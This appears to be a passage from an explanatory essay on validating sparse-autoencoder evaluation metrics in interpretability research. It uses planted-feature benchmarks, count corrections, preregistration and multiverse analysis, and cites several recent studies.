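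With no tilt, the error is $q$. A small tilt lowers the first term by about $2q\theta$ and raises the second by only about $(1-q)\theta^2$, so some tilt always helps. For $q=0.5$, the best tilt is 32°. It cuts the error from 0.50 to 0.19, but the latent's cosine similarity with feature 1 drops to 0.85. (An SAE's bias term can absorb the average level of feature 0. What then matters is whether feature 0 is more or less common than usual alongside feature 1, which explains the negative amounts.)

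A larger data set, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, gave these results:

| L0 of the SAE | Learned latents |
|---|---|
| 5 | all mix correlated features |
| 11 | all correct |
| 18 | some mix features, many are correct |

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the 50 correct directions had an error of 4.88. Researchers who compare SAEs by reconstruction error at equal L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary. Raising L0 later in training doesn't fully correct the latents. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end of training, while one whose L0 came down from 20 learned the right features.

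Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a measurable sign of mixing. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions become more similar. In the planted data, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs trained on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing also worked best at around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse. They say this measure is more useful for ruling out a bad L0 than for finding the best one, because the curve can be nearly flat over a wide range.

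### Most of the variance, almost none of the features

Matching L0 to the data isn't always enough. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

| SAE type | How it limits the active latents | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
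|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | keeps the 20 largest activations on each input | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | keeps the largest activations in a batch, 20 per input on average | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | learns a threshold for each latent | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | must also reconstruct from its first latents alone | almost none | 7–9% |

The three types that failed still explained 67% to 73% of the variance, which many researchers would accept as a decent reconstruction. High explained variance is therefore very weak evidence that an SAE has found the features.

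The features in these data are unusually crowded. By a rough calculation, an SAE with all 3,200 correct directions would choose the right ones only about a third of the time if it activated the 20 that best matched each input. The correct dictionary may therefore reconstruct the data worse than a wrong one, as it does when L0 is too low. Still, the task is solvable, since TopK solved it when all features were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on the number of active features per input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

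Because the planted features fire at different rates, an SAE's score depends heavily on whether one counts features or firings. The most common feature fires on 6% of samples and the rarest on about three in a million, and the SAEs recovered mostly the common ones. If the recovered features are exactly the most common, the 43% that TopK recovered account for about 99% of all firings, and the 7% to 9% that the other SAEs recovered account for 50% to 59%. Someone looking for a rare but dangerous concept should care about the share of features recovered.

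Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four types on SynthSAEBench. They report each feature's best cosine similarity with any latent, averaged over features:

| SAE type | Explained variance, L0 20 | Similarity, L0 20 | Similarity, L0 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Every type has better directions at an L0 of 100 than at 20, even though only 34 features are active on average. This is further evidence that cosine measures hardly penalise a high L0. Matryoshka comes last here, but it had the best matched cosine in the tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The two teams used different training settings and slightly different measures, so neither ranking establishes which type is best.

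### Testing the tests

Researchers can also use planted data to check whether a popular score measures what they want it to. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five types at seven L0 levels. He added an oracle whose directions and activations exactly match those of the first 4,096 features.

He then rebuilt three of the SAEBench tests with planted features in place of human concepts. A sparse probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is firing, or whether at least one of two features is. SCR removes the latents most associated with an unwanted attribute, and in his version that attribute is a second planted feature. TPP uses groups of four sibling features from the hierarchy.

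These are the rank correlations between each score and the two truth measures across the 35 SAEs:

| Score | Matched cosine | F1 of firing |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, $k=1$ | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features, $k=16$ | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, mixed combinations, $k=16$ | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| TPP, top 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, top 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, top 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
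| SCR, top 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, top 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

The mixed combinations include features for which the SAE has no latent. Chanin counts a score as valid if it tracks either truth measure, which gives each score two chances to pass.

Sparse probing does best, but it mainly tracks how well an SAE recovers feature directions. A probe can learn its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that fires too often barely reduces its accuracy. A peak in sparse probing is therefore poor evidence that latents fire at the right times, which weakens the argument that language-model SAEs need an L0 of about 200. Sparse probing also saturates. With $k=16$, probes on nearly every SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' matched cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

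SCR has a worse problem. At the standard setting of top 10, it ranks the oracle, an SAE with no errors, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. At top 500, better SAEs tend to get lower scores, possibly because removing 500 latents from a good SAE deletes many whole features, possibly including the one the classifier is supposed to detect. In a worse SAE, each feature is spread over more latents, so some of it survives.

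TPP at top 10 is unrelated to the quality of the directions. At top 500 the correlation is positive, but it is higher (0.71) when the test uses features for which the SAE has no latents. TPP therefore probably measures something other than how well the SAE isolates its own features.

The table omits automated interpretability and RAVEL because both need concepts that people can put into words, and planted features don't correspond to any such concepts. Data with planted features therefore can't be used to check the score behind many claims that latents are interpretable.

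### Setting a cutoff and correcting a count

If a score does track the truth, planted data can also help set a cutoff for it:

1. Train an SAE on planted data and score every latent.
2. Use the planted features to label each latent as single-concept or not.
3. For every possible cutoff, record the hit rate $h$ (the share of single-concept latents that pass) and the false-positive rate $f$ (the share of other latents that pass).
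4. Pick the cutoff with the best trade-off for the purpose at hand, and apply it to the real SAE.

The second step needs its own cutoff. Korznikov and colleagues used 0.8, which is rather lenient for this purpose because a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to one feature can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a perpendicular feature.

Even a good cutoff overcounts single-concept latents when they are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 latents are truly single-concept, and the score has a hit rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 80 of the 100 and 45 of the other 900. A paper that counts the flagged latents would report 125 single-concept latents, including 45 that are not.

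But if the researcher knows both rates, the count can be corrected. When the true share is $\pi$, the expected share of flagged latents is $h\pi + f(1-\pi)$. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi=\frac{\text{share flagged}-f}{h-f}=\frac{0.125-0.05}{0.80-0.05}=10\%$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate a disease's prevalence from the results of an imperfect test. Its denominator is the informedness of the cutoff, so a score that barely separates the two groups gives a very unstable estimate.

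The correction removes much of the dependence on the cutoff. Here are three cutoffs applied to the same 1,000 latents:

| Cutoff | Hit rate | False-positive rate | Latents flagged | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lenient | 95% | 20% | 275 | 10% |
| medium | 80% | 5% | 125 | 10% |
| strict | 50% | 1% | 59 | 10% |

Without the correction, three papers could report 28%, 13% and 6% for the same SAE. The corrected figure still has sampling error. If the 1,000 latents are a random sample from a much larger dictionary, the 95% interval for the medium cutoff runs from about 7% to 13%, even if both rates are known exactly. The correction also doesn't show which 45 of the 125 flagged latents were flagged incorrectly.

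All this assumes that $h$ and $f$ are the same on real data as on planted data, and sometimes they clearly aren't. The stability test for place cells accepted 24% of simulated cells without a place field but only 16.5% of all real cells, so the formula would give a negative number of place cells.

### If real features are unlike planted ones

The main objection to planted data is that they are built to fit the theory under test. SAEs rest on the idea that a network's activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and SynthSAEBench builds its activations that way, so success on such data can't show that a language model's activations have the same structure.

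Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and describe their benchmark as a lower bound. They argue that if an SAE fails when the theory is true by construction, it has little hope on a real model. This is a good argument as long as the planted data are no harder than real activations in other ways, but they might be harder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would need a billion features to have as much overlap between directions as SynthSAEBench does. In the data of Korznikov and colleagues, a feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour is roughly 0.36, more than twice as high as in SynthSAEBench. An SAE could fail on such data because the directions overlap so much, rather than because it has a flaw that matters in practice.

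Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point out that their data reproduce several patterns seen in language models, such as the tendency of Matryoshka SAEs to probe well but reconstruct poorly. This is some evidence that the data are realistic, though different data could produce the same patterns. They admit that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly those features are correlated, and that some concepts may not be single directions.

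Mathematical proofs about SAEs face the same objection. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features fully unless these are extremely sparse. In one example, two features point in opposite directions with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. The input contains only the difference, so the SAE gives 0.2 for the first feature and 0 for the second. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a training method that adjusts each latent's bias recovers every feature. The two results are compatible because the first concerns the features' activations and the second their directions. But both proofs assume that the inputs are sparse sums of fixed directions, so they can't show whether a language model fits that description.

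A more practical worry is that a score's validity may depend on the details of the planted data. Chanin repeated part of the audit on three variants of SynthSAEBench. These are the correlations with the matched cosine among trained SAEs:

| Planted data | SAEs | SCR, top 10 | Sparse probing, single features, $k=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 35 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| more variable strengths | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
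| features fire half as often | 5 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| features fire 1.5 times as often | 5 | −0.10 | 1.00 |

Noise could explain SCR's swing from 0.90 to −0.10, although Chanin argues that it can't. Each variant has only five trained SAEs and one random draw of tasks, and with so few SAEs only a perfect rank correlation is significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.65 everywhere, values of 0.90 and −0.10 wouldn't be very surprising. SCR's ranking of the oracle and its correlation of −0.64 across 35 SAEs are better reasons to distrust it. Sparse probing also falls to 0.00 on one variant, which Chanin attributes to an irregular relationship between L0 and the matched cosine there.

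Still, a researcher who had used only one of these variants could have concluded that SCR was excellent or that it was useless. Calibrating on several planted data sets and reporting the range is safer. In the example with 125 flagged latents, suppose the hit rate stays at 80% but the false-positive rate varies from 2% to 10% between data sets. The corrected count then ranges from 135 down to 36, so reporting only a single figure of 100 would understate the uncertainty.

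Other tests give up some of the answer key in exchange for more realistic activations:

| Test | What the researcher knows | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Planted directions | every feature and every firing | real features may not be sparse sums of directions |
| Compiled program | the algorithm that the network runs | no training produced the weights |
| Trained-in circuit | the algorithm and which parts carry it out | training forced the network to use it |
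| Board game | the position after every move | the network may represent the position differently, or only partly |

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the second and third approaches. A tool called Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings on such networks may not carry over to trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem by training networks to carry out a known algorithm in chosen parts while preventing the other parts from affecting the output. These networks keep the circuits of the Tracr originals but are more realistic. Gupta and colleagues built them to test methods that search for circuits, so they don't come with the correct answers needed to score latents.

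Board games come closest to the ordinary use of SAEs. A network can learn chess or Othello from records of games, without planted features, and the moves determine where every piece stands. A researcher can then check whether a latent fires exactly when there is a knight on f3. Chanin notes that Karvonen and colleagues ran this kind of evaluation on both games. Such data are better for estimating hits than false positives, because a latent that matches none of the researcher's listed board properties may be polysemantic or respond to a single concept that nobody listed, such as a threat to the queen.

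## Fixing the choices in advance and reporting the alternatives

Several scores may pass calibration, and a researcher then has to choose among them. Choosing after seeing the results makes false findings more common, even when the researcher runs only one test and doesn't mean to mislead anyone.

### One test can hide many

Suppose a researcher tests 20 differences that don't exist, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

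$$1-0.95^{20}=64\%$$

Scores of the same latents are usually correlated, which lowers this figure. For normally distributed test statistics, it falls to about 42% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and to about 16% if every correlation is 0.9.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a single test has the same problem as running 20 tests and reporting only the best, if different data would have led the researcher to a different test. They discuss two studies of women's menstrual cycles that appeared in the same psychology journal in the same year. One compared days 6–14 with all other days and found a difference in clothing colour. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and found a difference in voting intentions, which ran in opposite directions for single and married women. Gelman and Loken argue that another comparison would have seemed just as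 natural if the data had come out differently, though they don't accuse either team of trying several.

The same thing can easily happen with SAEs. Suppose someone plots two independent scores for two dictionaries and tests only the score with the larger gap, assuming it must be less noisy. This person runs only one test, but its false-positive rate is $1-0.95^2$, or 9.75%. With 20 scores, the rate is 64%, the same as if they had run all 20 tests. Disclosing the number of tests therefore isn't enough. Gelman (2016) points out in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that a valid p-value depends on what the researchers would have done with other data.

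Papers without p-values have this problem too. If a new design is no better than the old one on four independent, equally noisy scores, its best score will still, on average, show an improvement of about one standard deviation of the noise.

Gelman and Loken add that this matters little when real differences are large and measurements are precise, so a large gap between a trained SAE and a random one is fairly safe. Gaps between similar SAE designs are much more vulnerable because they are often close to the smallest reliable difference.

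Researchers sometimes say they would have run the same analysis no matter what data they got. Gelman and Loken ask why, in that case, the researchers didn't preregister it.

### A model preregistration

*Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) defines preregistration as stating what you will do in a study, and what you expect to find, before you do it. Here is a plan for testing the claim that dictionary A is more monosemantic than dictionary B, where A and B are two SAE designs, each trained from several seeds.

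The researcher needs some latents that are known to be polysemantic, and can make each one by adding the activations of two random latents from a third SAE, C. Nearly all of these merged latents will respond to at least two unrelated concepts. The numbers in the plan are illustrative.

| Choice | What the plan fixes |
|---|---|
| Claim | the share of single-concept latents is more than 5 percentage points higher in A than in B |
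| Training | same layer, training text, width (16,384 latents) and L0 (60); ten seeds per design, listed in advance |
| Data for scoring | 100 million tokens from a named collection, none of them used in training or in the pilot |
| Latents | 500 per SAE, drawn at random from the whole dictionary |
| Dead latents | a latent that fires on fewer than 20 tokens stays in the count and fails |
| Statistic | accuracy at finding an intruder among four genuine examples, over 40 trials, with examples from the latent's whole activation range and a named judge and prompt |
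| Cutoff | 0.60, the accuracy that only 5% of merged latents from C reach |
| Aggregation | the share of latents that pass in each SAE, averaged over the ten seeds |
| Smallest difference that counts | 5 percentage points |
| Result that refutes the claim | a 95% interval for A's advantage that lies entirely below 5 points |
| Failed training runs | replace with the next seed on the list, and report them |

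Some of these choices are debatable. Counting dead latents as failures prevents a design from improving its percentage by letting difficult latents die, but someone who only cares about working latents could reasonably exclude them. Either choice is acceptable if researchers commit to it in the plan before anyone knows which one favours A.

If merged latents do almost as well as ordinary ones in the pilot, the statistic can't support the claim, and the researcher should replace it before freezing the plan. The pilot should also estimate how much the share varies between seeds. If the standard deviation is 3 points, ten seeds per design give a 95% interval of about ±2.8 points for the difference between designs. If A's true advantage is 10 points, the plan has about a 94% chance of supporting the claim with ten seeds per design, but only about 63% with five.

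For the verdict, the plan can adapt a rule from Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*:

| 95% interval for A's advantage | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| entirely above 5 points | supported | 6.2 to 11.8 |
| entirely below 5 points | refuted | −1.8 to 3.8 |
| includes 5 points | inconclusive | 3.2 to 8.8 |
| no valid comparison | undefined | A can't reach the planned L0 |

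A refuted claim doesn't imply that A and B are equal, because A could still be slightly better. Without the inconclusive verdict, a researcher might report the interval 3.2 to 8.8 as a success because it excludes zero.

### Forty results instead of one

A preregistered test controls the rate of false positives, but it can't show whether another reasonable choice would have given a different answer. A multiverse analysis shows this by running every reasonable combination of choices. *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* (2022) defines "reasonable" as having firm theoretical and statistical support, and notes that the number of combinations grows quickly. Five decisions with four options each give 1,024 combinations.

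Suppose the researcher varies three choices in the plan:

- **Statistic (4):** intruder accuracy; purity, which measures how well a latent's activation ranks texts that fit its explanation above those that don't; the ranking test from DAME; and the MonoSemanticity score with a text encoder.
- **Cutoff (5):** the score that 20%, 10%, 5%, 2% or 1% of merged latents reach, calibrated separately for each statistic.
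- **Aggregation (2):** every latent counts equally, or in proportion to its total activation.

These are the 40 results, as A's advantage in percentage points. The numbers are made up, and each has an interval of ±2.8.

| Statistic | Latents count | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | equally | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Intruder | by activation | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
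| Purity | equally | 11 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Purity | by activation | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| DAME | equally | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| DAME | by activation | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| MonoSemanticity | equally | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| MonoSemanticity | by activation | −1 | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 |

The preregistered result, the 10 in the top row, supports the claim. Of the 40 results, 18 support it, 5 are inconclusive and 17 refute it.

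*Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) recommends looking first at the range and distribution of the results. The results fall into two groups, with intruder accuracy and purity giving between 5 and 12 points, and DAME and MonoSemanticity giving between −4 and 5. The overall average of 4.5 points is not typical of either group.

The next step is to find which choice matters most. A's average advantage ranges from −1.7 to 9.3 points across statistics, from 2.6 to 6.1 across cutoffs, and from 3.6 to 5.4 across aggregations, so the conclusion depends mainly on the statistic. A fair summary would be that A has more latents whose texts a judge finds coherent, but its advantage doesn't extend to DAME or MonoSemanticity, so the claim that A is "more monosemantic" is too broad.

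A next step is to check whether more of A's latents fire on a single word, wherever it occurs. This could explain the split, because a judge would easily spot the word, but the surrounding texts would have little in common, so their embeddings would not be very similar.

The 40 results are not independent tests, because they all come from the same 20 SAEs. *Boba* (2020) describes one solution, which is to shuffle the variable of interest. Here the researcher would randomly reassign the labels "A" and "B" to the 20 SAEs, recompute the whole table, and repeat this many times. With these numbers, shuffling would almost never produce 18 supporting results, so lucky training runs are an unlikely explanation. However, this test doesn't show which statistics to trust.

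### Published cases where the choices matter

Real comparisons of SAEs can also depend on the statistic. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compared Matryoshka SAEs with standard ones on a small language model. The two designs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation scores, a small-to-medium difference, but by 0.10 on purity and 0.01 on fuzzing. A paper that reported only fuzzing would have found no difference.

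Van der Ben and colleagues also found that drawing new example texts changes the simulation scores of individual latents a great deal. The ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another no more than chance would predict. The researchers conclude that comparisons between papers may reflect such details rather than the SAEs. But averaging over about 250 latents should cancel most of the noise from random draws, so this noise is a better reason to distrust a list of top latents than a comparison of averages. Averaging doesn't cancel the disagreement between statistics in the same way.

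Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a much larger multiverse on circuits, sets of connections that supposedly carry out one task. Seven choices, with every option taken from published work, gave 15,840 combinations. Mahale summarized each circuit in a short statement of its size and main location in the network. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that the circuit was large and mainly in the early layers, and the next most common was that it was small and mainly in the late layers. The evaluation metric was the most influential choice, but even two combinations that used the same metric gave different statements 59.4% of the time.

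Pooled figures like these can mislead. Fewer than half of the combinations produced a circuit, and one of the four metrics accounted for 52% of those that did. Mahale reports that statements about discovered circuits disagreed more often than statements about random ones overall (73% against 68%), but less often among circuits of the same size (27% against 42%). The 73.2% figure is specific to this mix of options, and to one model and one task.

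### Two cutoffs of 0.5 in the Boltz-1 study

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* fixed its cutoffs in advance and then varied them. The study tests whether researchers can save money by judging only "stable" latents, which reappear in SAEs trained from other seeds. A latent's stability is its average cosine similarity to its matches in two other SAEs. The study judges latents with a stability of at least 0.5, and calls a latent interpretable if the judge's accuracy at finding the intruder is at least 0.5.

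Without the filter, 17 of 141 latents counted as interpretable, so finding one took 8.3 evaluations on average. With the filter, nine of 17 did, or one per 1.9 evaluations. The study then varied the stability cutoff:

| Stability cutoff | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|
| below about 0.25 | almost none, since it keeps at least 72% of latents |
| 0.35 to 0.70 | 1.6 to 2.8 evaluations per interpretable latent |
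| above 0.75 | unclear, since fewer than six latents remain |

The filter also saved evaluations with accuracy cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. A stability cutoff of 0.60 would have needed only 1.6 evaluations per find, fewer than the 0.5 cutoff needed, which supports the claim that nobody tuned the 0.5. The size of the saving is less certain, with an estimated factor of 4.4 and a 95% interval from 2.2 to 8.5. The filter also misses many interpretable latents, as it found between 29% and 71% of them at stability cutoffs from 0.35 to 0.70.

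The sweep tests the cutoffs but not the frequency band, which the researchers chose after seeing where stability seemed to help. In a separate analysis that used biological labels instead of a judge, stable latents within the sampled frequency band were about twice as likely as latents in general to match a known concept. Stable latents had no such advantage among the fifth of latents that fire most often.

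The sweep also keeps the same statistic throughout, so no change of cutoff could have revealed that "interpretable" in this study mostly means "fires on a consistent amino acid". A simple rule based only on which amino acids the latent had fired on found the intruder in 36% of trials, compared with 34% for the language model. The rule also passed 16 of the 17 interpretable latents.

This finding led the researchers to a simpler filter, which keeps latents that fire on one amino acid at least half the time. It needs only one SAE and found 14 of the 17 interpretable latents, with 1.8 evaluations per latent found. Because the researchers thought of it after seeing the same 141 latents, they label the comparison exploratory and call for a test on new ones.

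### What researchers have tried so far

Machine learning researchers have tried preregistration on a small scale. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop*, a 2021 proposal, describes a format in which authors submit a paper without results, reviewers judge the argument and the design, and the authors run the experiments after acceptance. The proposal followed a 2019 trial in computer vision and a 2020 pilot, whose papers appear in PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*. The pilot's organisers wanted to reduce wasted effort. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* argues that when only positive results are rewarded, many groups unknowingly repeat each other's failures.

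Van Miltenburg and colleagues argued for preregistration in research on language. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, argued for it in prediction, where researchers may reuse test data without meaning to. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out an ambiguity about whether reviewers assess the plan itself. This matters for interpretability because date-stamping a plan doesn't reveal a poor statistic, but a reviewer might catch it before the experiment.

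Preregistration is still rare in interpretability, and the clearest examples date from the second half of 2026. They include Richards and Mahale's work, Chen's study of automated scores, and a study of feature absorption by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*.

| Study | Preregistered prediction or question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Richards | activation space twists more along pairs of active latents than along mixed pairs | about 25% less |
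| Zhang and colleagues | a correlation of −0.6 or lower | +0.41 |
| Mahale | statements about circuits disagree in over 20% of pairs | 73.2% |
| Chen | does a rule that never reads the explanation score two dictionaries at least 0.03 apart? | 0.028 apart, "not resolved" |

Two of the three predictions failed, both with results in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Four studies are far too few to estimate how often predictions fail, but a researcher without a plan could easily have left these results out or explained them away.

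Chen also used preregistration to test a version of the mark-counting rule that doesn't require the number of marks the decoys have as an input. Chen chose this version after seeing the original rule's result, and its balanced accuracy on the same data was 0.905. Chen then froze the rule and tested it on 500 new latents, where it scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models.

A claim of preregistration is only as credible as the record behind it. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of language models, reports that its plan is in a private repository without an independent time stamp. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) used a public registry and disclosed that its researchers had already seen some of one model's results. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) includes a table that labels every analysis as preregistered, governed by a rule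 written before the run, exploratory, or a pilot. Such a table takes almost no work to add and shows readers which results the plan covers.

### Three objections

Interpretability researchers often learn what to measure by looking at latents, so a plan written too early could make them miss the most interesting ones. Gelman and Loken don't object to exploration, and they often think of new comparisons themselves after seeing the data. They ask only that researchers treat such results as uncertain.

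Researchers can explore one set of units and then test the resulting hypothesis on another. This is easier in interpretability than in psychology, because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) often has thousands of latents and most studies score only a few hundred. But latents from the same SAE all come from one training run, so testing a claim about an SAE design also requires SAEs that the researcher didn't use for exploration.

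Zhang and colleagues have a theory of when an SAE represents a family of words, such as apples, bananas and pears, through a shared "fruit" direction. Their prediction failed on the preregistered score, which was the share of a family's words that had the same most active latent. That share tends to be higher by chance in small families. They then developed a different statistic on 50 families, froze it, and applied it to families they hadn't used. The correlations on the new families were −0.61 in one layer and −0.91 in another, close to the −0.68 and −0.93 on the original families.

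This is good evidence that the new statistic works on new families, though only for SAEs trained on one small model. When Zhang and colleagues corrected the preregistered score for family size, the correlation was near zero, so the theory's original prediction is still unsupported. The paper reports the failed prediction in detail, but its abstract mentions only the successful test.

A second objection is that nobody yet knows which measures are good, so a preregistered study may give a reliable answer to the wrong question. The failed score in *HiPACE* is an example. To address this, *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests that researchers state in the plan how they will choose a measure, or run preliminary experiments. In the model plan, the researcher could commit to whichever of the four statistics best separates merged latents from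 ordinary ones in SAE C. This wouldn't raise the rate of false positives, because the choice uses no data from A or B.

The objection to multiverse analysis is that people can pad it. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect, and that there is no "correct" multiverse. In the example, 18 of 40 results (45%) support the claim. A critic could lower that to 18 of 80 (23%) by adding four statistics that can't detect any difference, and a supporter could raise it to 18 of 20 (90%) by leaving out DAME and MonoSemanticity.

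Researchers can partly address the problem by listing the options in advance, with a reason for each. Mahale's rule of using only published options prevents people from inventing bad ones, but many published statistics are poor. A stronger rule would allow a statistic only if it separates merged latents from ordinary ones. Publishing the whole table also helps, because readers can then ignore the rows they distrust.

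Statistics that measure different things may belong in separate tables. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which applies multiverse analysis to social science, keeps two types of regression apart because they estimate different quantities. A researcher could likewise separate a judge's assessment of how coherent a latent's texts are from the similarity of the texts' embeddings, and draw a conclusion about each. The researcher also has to decide this before seeing the results, because otherwise they could move the statistics that disagree into a separate table.
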